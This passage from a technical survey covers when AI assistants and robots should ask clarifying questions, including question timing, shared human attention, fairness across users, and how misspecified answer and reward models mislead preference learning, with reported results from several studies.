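When questions carried the highest penalty, the assistant did worse than one that never asked. An assistant with correct probabilities would not do worse on average, because it asks only when the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. The model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Its probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and mistakes about diseases were penalized ten times as heavily.

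Dong and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it has no confidence threshold to tune, but someone still has to choose the cost per question. They assign the same cost to the tenth question as to the first, which they describe as a first approximation until researchers know more about mental effort. The formula can accept a rising cost. To represent fatigue as well, the assistant would have to treat later answers as less accurate.

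### When a clarification comes too late

A question can also lose value while the assistant works, because part of the job may already rest on a wrong guess. If the robot has carried half the trays in the wrong style, the answer can improve only the other half. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

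where C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information.

The researchers measured the effect on 84 tasks for AI agents, each with a piece of the instructions missing. The agents could not ask for the missing piece. The researchers supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions a fully informed agent needed. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Goal" means the agent did not know what to produce, and "input" means it did not know which data to use.

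| Missing piece and type of task | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, short tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, code repair | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

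On the short tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal 10% of the way through and hardly at all by 70%. The benefit of learning the input was smaller but declined more gradually. Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Their code-repair results contradict this, since the agents did better with a clarification at 90% than with none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences are unreliable.

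In a separate test on office tasks, the agents, all models from late 2025, could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the results from the short tasks apply here, these questions came too late to settle what the user wanted, though not always too late to settle which data to use.

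### Several tasks sharing one person's attention

Waiting to ask can help if the assistant can find the answer itself, for instance in the user's emails or notes. The choice is harder when several agents work for the same person, because each question delays the others. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, with separate penalties for sending a question, answering it, searching for the information, and leaving a task unfinished for another period. An agent can keep searching after it has asked and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is then interrupted but doesn't have to answer.

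Because the agent cannot take back an interruption, its cost affects when to ask but not whether to keep searching afterwards. An agent that has asked should continue to search while the person is unavailable if

chance that the next search succeeds × (cost of answering + cost of delay / chance that the person is available) > cost of a search

Suppose answering costs 1, each period of delay costs 1, each search costs 0.1, and the person is available in half of all periods. The information is in the records with probability 0.6, and if it is there, each search finds it half the time. An agent that has asked should keep searching until five searches have failed. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it costs 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it costs 8, after three.

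An agent with other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because it can continue that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching would take time away from the work. In one of the model's examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one extra unit of work, even though both agents behave optimally. An assistant that asks few questions therefore does not always use someone's attention well.

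The best question to answer first can also depend on which other questions are waiting. In another example, the person can answer one question per period. Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and there is a 75% chance that its agent can find the answer in the records. Task B costs 1 per period, and the chance is 10%. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.100, compared with 6.135 for answering B first. If there is also a task C, which costs 0.5 per period and which only the person can resolve, answering B first is better, at 7.360 compared with 7.650. A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free to answer C. A score computed for each task separately would rank A and B the same way with or without C, so it cannot produce both orders.

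Wang and colleagues therefore add a charge for each pair of tasks that compete for the person. If both tasks need the person and have no other work left, the charge is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by the chance that the person is available. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the charge is 1 / 0.5 = 2. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum, 18% below always asking, and 29% below searching once before asking.

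They also tested it with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers, using a scripted person. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and search costs were high, the agents asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks instead of 4.0. Their total cost was on average 11.2% lower than under a policy that ignored the competition for attention, although the saving varied widely across the ten sets. When the person was always available and search costs were high, the two policies made the same choices. In the model, people always answer correctly and never tire, so it accounts for the burden of interruptions but not for their answers getting worse.

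### Who benefits from more questions

An assistant that minimises the average burden may ask people with unusual tastes too few questions. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study an assistant that asks about some of a person's preferences and guesses the rest from what is common. If nine in ten people belong to the majority and there are only a few preferences to learn, the average person is best off when the assistant asks nothing, but the minority then gets what the majority wants.

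To test the idea on real preferences, they used rankings of ten types of sushi by 5,000 people, and counted a person as liking a type if it was in their top two. The assistant asked about k types and filled in the others with the most likely values. Each person's utility was

U = 10 − 0.3k − number of wrong guesses

and the researchers chose k to maximise

W = E[Σ U^(1−γ)] / (1 − γ)

where the sum runs over people and γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 this is total utility, and larger values give more weight to the people who are worst off. The best number of questions was 4 at γ = 0, 9 at γ = 5 and 10 at γ = 10.

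This follows from the formula for U. After ten questions, everyone has a utility of 10 − 3 = 7. After four, a person has 8.8 minus the number of wrong guesses. Four questions are therefore better for people with at most one wrong guess, and ten are better for everyone else.

But the rise to ten depends on how the assistant guesses. Each person likes exactly two types, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed that nobody liked any type would make two mistakes per person. Everyone would have a utility of 8, which is as equal as the result of asking all ten questions and better for everyone. In Park and colleagues' theoretical model, where the assistant can hedge its guesses in this way and each question lowers utility more, the best number of questions can rise as aversion to inequality grows and then fall back to zero.

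They also assume a question is equally burdensome for everyone. If people with unusual tastes have less time or find answering harder, asking them more questions would reduce inequality by less than the model predicts.

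## When the learner's model of the answers is wrong

The robot scores a question before the owner replies, by predicting how likely each reply is and how far it would shift the posterior. Both predictions come from the robot's own hypotheses and answer model, so if these are wrong, the score can be wrong too. For this reason, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), which studies learners that watch someone still learning a task, does not use mutual information to judge a learner whose model of the person is wrong.

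A wrong model can cause false exhaustion, in which the learner calculates that no answer can help when one could. It can also cause false information, in which the learner expects to learn something from answers that carry no information about it.

### False exhaustion

Suppose the owner has moved the vase into the room where the robot records its clips, but the designer never gave the robot a feature for vases. The robot could show two clips that differ only in how close it passes to the vase. Under every hypothesis, the two clips have the same reward and the owner is equally likely to choose either, so the robot calculates an information gain of zero. But the owner would always choose the clip in which the robot stays farther from the vase. A robot that put even odds on the vase mattering would calculate an information gain of 0.311 bits for the same question.

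Asking anyway would not help, because no reply would change the posterior. The proof that the gain stays at zero once it reaches zero still holds, but only within the robot's model.

A learner can also be too sure of a wrong hypothesis when its hypothesis set contains the true one. Merker and colleagues point out that a robot that starts from careless demonstrations inherits their errors and has to use its early questions to correct them. Suppose the demonstrations have left it wrongly 99% sure that the owner does not care about some feature. A noiseless question about that feature then has an expected gain of only 0.081 bits, compared with 1 bit at even odds, so the robot will put off asking it even though this is the error it most needs to correct.

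Choosing questions by information gain can make a wrong model harder to notice. Suppose the owner likes a medium carrying speed best and rates how unpleasant each speed is. With speeds scaled from −1 (slowest) to 1 (fastest), the owner rates speed x as x². The robot assumes that ratings follow a straight line. Its uncertainty about the line is always greatest at one of the ends, so it asks only about the slowest and fastest speeds. The owner rates both at 1, so the robot fits a flat line at 1 and concludes that speed makes no difference. Ratings at random speeds would also have produced a flat line, but at 1/3, with one sixth of the average squared error, and their scatter would have been more than a straight line could explain.

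*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) introduces this problem with a similar curve. In the paper's simulations, the harm from choosing questions by information gain grew as the assumed model moved further from the truth, and shrank when the learner assumed noisier answers. Both results also held in a simulated preference-learning experiment.

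In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people making moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. The learner assumed that each person chose by a weighted sum of the features it could see. When the person also used features hidden from the learner, accuracy fell, and so did the advantage of choosing questions by information gain over choosing them at random. When the person used if-then rules on a few features, information gain did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

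### Strength of preference inferred from noise

A robot that uses the Bradley-Terry model expects repeated answers to the same question to distinguish a reward function from twice that function, but only because the noise it assumes gives the two functions different error rates.

With β = 1, the robot that did not know whether its owner prefers careful carrying by 1 unit or by 3 expects a "careful" reply 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. Suppose the difference is 1, but the owner never makes mistakes and so always replies "careful". Each reply multiplies the odds in favour of 3 by 0.953 / 0.731 = 1.30. After ten replies the odds are 14 to 1, and the robot is 93% sure of the wrong hypothesis. After twenty it is 99.5% sure. The owner would have given the same replies if the difference had been 3, so the replies contained no information about which hypothesis was right.

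The error matters once the robot has to carry the soup. If the robot carries it carefully, the soup gets cold, which loses 2 units. After the ten replies, the robot expects careful carrying to be better by 0.87 units, but it is actually worse by 1 unit.

An owner who does make mistakes can mislead the robot in the same way. If the difference is 1 and the owner's β is 3, the owner picks the careful clip 95% of the time. The designer has fixed β at 1, so the robot infers a difference of 3, and more answers make it more confident in that wrong figure. Treating β as unknown would have revealed that the answers fit a difference of 1 with a β of 3 equally well.

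A safer question is one whose answer depends directly on the strength of the preference. The robot can ask whether the owner would rather have hot soup carried fast or cold soup carried carefully. An owner with a difference of 1 prefers the hot soup and one with a difference of 3 prefers the cold soup, so their answers differ even if neither ever makes a mistake.

### Judging a clip by its rewards or by its decisions

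The amount of noise is only one part of an answer model. Another is what people compare when they look at two clips. Most learners assume that people add up the rewards within each clip, a total that researchers call the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results,

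regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward obtainable from a given situation onwards. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return, because the scrape is the only damage in either. But it ends with a crash about to happen, so its regret is much higher. When luck plays a part, Knox and colleagues remove its effect, so that a good decision has no regret even if it turns out badly.

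The choice between the two models changes what a learner can find out. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action always pays 0, and a risky one pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11, when the average payoff is 0.5, but not if the prize is 9, when the average is −0.5. Someone who judges by return and makes no mistakes prefers the prize to 0, and 0 to −10, in both cases. Someone who judges by regret prefers either risky clip to the safe clip if the prize is 11, even the one where the gamble fails, and prefers the safe clip to both if the prize is 9.

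A robot that assumes the wrong model can overlook an informative question or become certain from an uninformative answer. A robot that assumes return calculates that every comparison has zero information gain. If the owner judges by regret, this is false exhaustion, because one answer would reveal the prize. A robot that assumes regret expects 1 bit from comparing the winning clip with the safe one. If the owner judges by return, they pick the winning clip whatever the prize is, and the robot becomes certain that the prize is 11. Had it compared the losing clip with the safe one instead, the owner would have picked the safe one and the robot would have become certain that the prize is 9, so its conclusion depends on which clip it showed.

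Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of clips determine which policies are best if people answer by regret, with or without noise. If people answer by return instead, noiseless comparisons may not determine the best policies. Even noisy return-based answers cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, which can determine whether an agent hurries to a goal or avoids it.

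The researchers tested which model describes people better by teaching participants what each outcome was worth for a delivery van on a grid, then asking them to compare short clips. They kept 1,812 answers from 50 people. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.69, the return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model therefore fits these people better, but neither model fits closely. One reason is that participants could answer "same", and both models assign that answer no probability. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

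### Reward models that predict answers and still fail

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows that testing a learned reward function on answers the learner has not seen can guarantee little. The researchers trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between clips for each of three simulated tasks: moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching a patient's itch. The clips ranged from expert to random behaviour, and the true reward function supplied the answers. They tested each network on 1,770 comparisons of other clips, then trained a policy to maximise the learned reward.

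| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored these bad policies above the good ones, so poor policy training does not explain the failures. The reaching arm folded up and spun because fast movement had been slightly correlated with reward in the training clips. In most feeding clips, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Researchers call it causal confusion when a learned reward relies on something that accompanies what the person wants but is not the reason for their choice.

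A missing feature had an even larger effect. When the network could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed reward learning rather than the ability to do the task.

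The new comparisons did not expose these errors because they came from the same kinds of clips as the old ones. Tien and colleagues also tried collecting comparisons during training, adding clips of the latest policy in each of 50 rounds, but the behaviour remained poor. This was a preliminary test, and they did not choose the comparisons by information gain.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the problem in a more controlled way. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always the same colour in the training comparisons for each task. When the task was to pick up the cube, the standard method predicted 98% of new answers correctly, but only 54% once the researchers swapped the colours. When the method worked from camera images, its accuracy on a pulling task fell from 100%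 to 5%, far below chance, because it had learned to judge by colour instead of size.

Training on two tasks with opposite colours raised accuracy only from 54% to 60%. Accuracy rose to 82% when each answer included a reason, such as "the cube is larger", and the training method made the learned preference depend on that reason. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000, this method reached 91%, while methods that did not use reasons in this way hardly improved. With reasons for only a quarter of the answers, accuracy was still 78%. The researchers generated both the answers and the reasons automatically, so the experiment did not test whether people give reasons this reliable.

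In reward models for language models, the length or style of a response can play the same role as the colour of the cube. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that filters out such features.

### When a language model estimates the value of its own questions

Both REVOIR and the assistant from Dong and colleagues rely on a language model to predict the user's replies, and its estimates can be wrong too. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, October 2026) tested such estimates in customer-service and shopping assistants with an interruption budget, a cap on how many optional questions an assistant may ask.

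One of their assistants screened its clarifying questions with a method adapted from Dong and colleagues. The language model listed up to five interpretations of what the user needed, proposed up to four questions and predicted the replies. A question's score was the expected rise in the probability of the most likely interpretation. The assistant could ask its best question when that question scored above 0.27.

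A second language model then rated each question's value from 0 to 10. It gave a high rating only if the task required the answer, the conversation did not already contain it, the assistant could not look it up, and the user could supply it. It saw the conversation up to the question, but not the reply or the outcome. Human annotators agreed with its comparisons of questions 90% of the time.

Among the questions that passed the screening, the rank correlation between estimated and judged value was 0.00. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the questions in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if there is no overall tendency either way. So the judge did not tend to rate questions with higher estimates more highly.

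Several things limit what the zero correlation shows. It leaves out the questions that the screening rejected or replaced, and removing the lowest estimates can weaken a correlation. It also pools three models and several kinds of task, which can hide a relationship within each. The two scores measure slightly different things. Asking for a price that is on the product page could make the assistant more certain, but the judge would consider the question worthless. Zhang and colleagues add that the result concerns their own implementation, not the original method, which did well in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

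A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence because it also measured success at the task. Two assistants had the same budget of one to three questions, but only one screened its questions. Both asked almost equally often. The screened questions were judged 8.8 points less valuable on a scale of 0 to 100, and the assistant that screened earned 4.5 points less reward on the task. The estimates thus led it to ask worse questions, as false information would. But the experiment covered only three models and one threshold, and it does not show whether the interpretations, their probabilities or the predicted replies were at fault.

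The study also shows false exhaustion. Another assistant checked each question against a record of what the user had already said, and on average its questions were more valuable. In the shopping task, however, it sometimes mistook options listed on a product page for preferences the user had expressed, and blocked questions it should have asked. With the same number of questions, the share of the user's requirements it discovered was 2.9 percentage points lower than for the assistant without this check. Requiring it to give a grounded reason for each blocked question halved the gap and raised the reward by 5.2 points on the three models tested.

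### Checks on the answer model

A learner cannot find these errors by watching its uncertainty fall, so it needs to test its model in ways the model could fail. In the soup example, ten replies reduced the robot's entropy from 1 bit to 0.35 bits while raising the probability it assigned to the wrong hypothesis.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spare questions that the score would not choose | Missing features, or a reward of the wrong shape | Features that never vary in the spare questions either |
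| Repeated questions | Unstable preferences, fatigue, or a wrong error rate | Whether consistent answers reflect a strong preference or a careful person |
| Comparing predicted with actual answers | Overconfidence, or consistent answers where the model predicts a coin toss | Errors that affect only situations outside the questions |
| A "neither" or "something else" reply | Options or features that the designer forgot | Anything the person does not notice or mention |

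The robot can set aside, say, one question in ten and choose it at random from as wide a range as possible. In the speed example, a single question about a medium speed would get a rating of 0 when the robot expected 1. Keswani and colleagues found that information gain has little advantage when the model is badly wrong, so the robot then loses little by asking random questions. But Tien and colleagues' results show that the random questions must not come from the same narrow range as the others. The best ones separate features that usually occur together, like the swapped colours, or show what the robot would do under its current reward function.

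**Repeated questions.** If the owner is 90% accurate and the errors are independent, two replies to the same question should agree 82% of the time. In a study of kidney allocation that Keswani and colleagues discuss, participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, six of which were repeated every day. On some of these six, 10% to 18% of replies differed from the participant's most common choice. For many participants, the weights that best explained their answers also changed from day to day. In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, choosing questions by information gain still outperformed choosing them at random when people wavered only between close options, but it lost almost all its advantage when their weights shifted from one question to the next. Repeats should be spaced out, since a person who remembers the earlier reply may repeat it.

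The robot can measure its surprise at each answer as −log₂ of the probability it had given that answer. If its model is right, the average surprise should be close to the average answer entropy it predicted. For an owner the robot believes is 90% accurate, the predicted entropy is 0.469 bits. If the owner is really 60% accurate, the average surprise will be 1.42 bits. But a matching average doesn't prove the model is right. The robot without a vase feature gives each answer a probability of 50%, so every reply has a surprise of exactly 1 bit, which matches the predicted entropy. The error shows only in the pattern of replies. If they really were coin tosses, ten in a row would agree only once in 512 times.

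Of these checks, only an open reply can reveal what is missing from the robot's hypotheses. An owner who can answer "something else" might mention the vase. The "About Equal" button that Bıyık and colleagues added is not a substitute, because their model treats it as a sign that the difference in reward is too small to notice. An owner who presses it because both clips are equally bad for the vase would only confirm the robot's mistake. If every hypothesis gives "something else" a probability of zero, Bayes' rule would have the robot divide by zero, so the designer has to decide in advance that this reply makes the robot stop and add hypotheses.

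### Errors that leave every answer unchanged

All these checks rely on the person's answers, so they cannot distinguish a correct model from a wrong one that gives every possible series of answers its true probability, including answers to spare, repeated and open questions. Each check raises an alarm for certain series of answers. Those series have the same total probability under the wrong model as in reality, so the alarm goes off exactly as often as it would if the robot's model were right. This remains true if the robot asks more questions or uses a stricter check.

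The owner with a difference of 1 and a β of 3 is such a case if the robot can ask only about carrying style. The robot's model has a difference of 3 and a β of 1, and every prediction it makes is correct. The robot could pass all four checks until it has to carry soup. Adding the soup question to the query set would expose the error, because the robot would predict that the owner chooses careful carrying 73% of the time, but the owner would do so only 5% of the time. No added comparison would expose an owner who reliably picks what they like less, so the designer can rule that owner out only by assumption.
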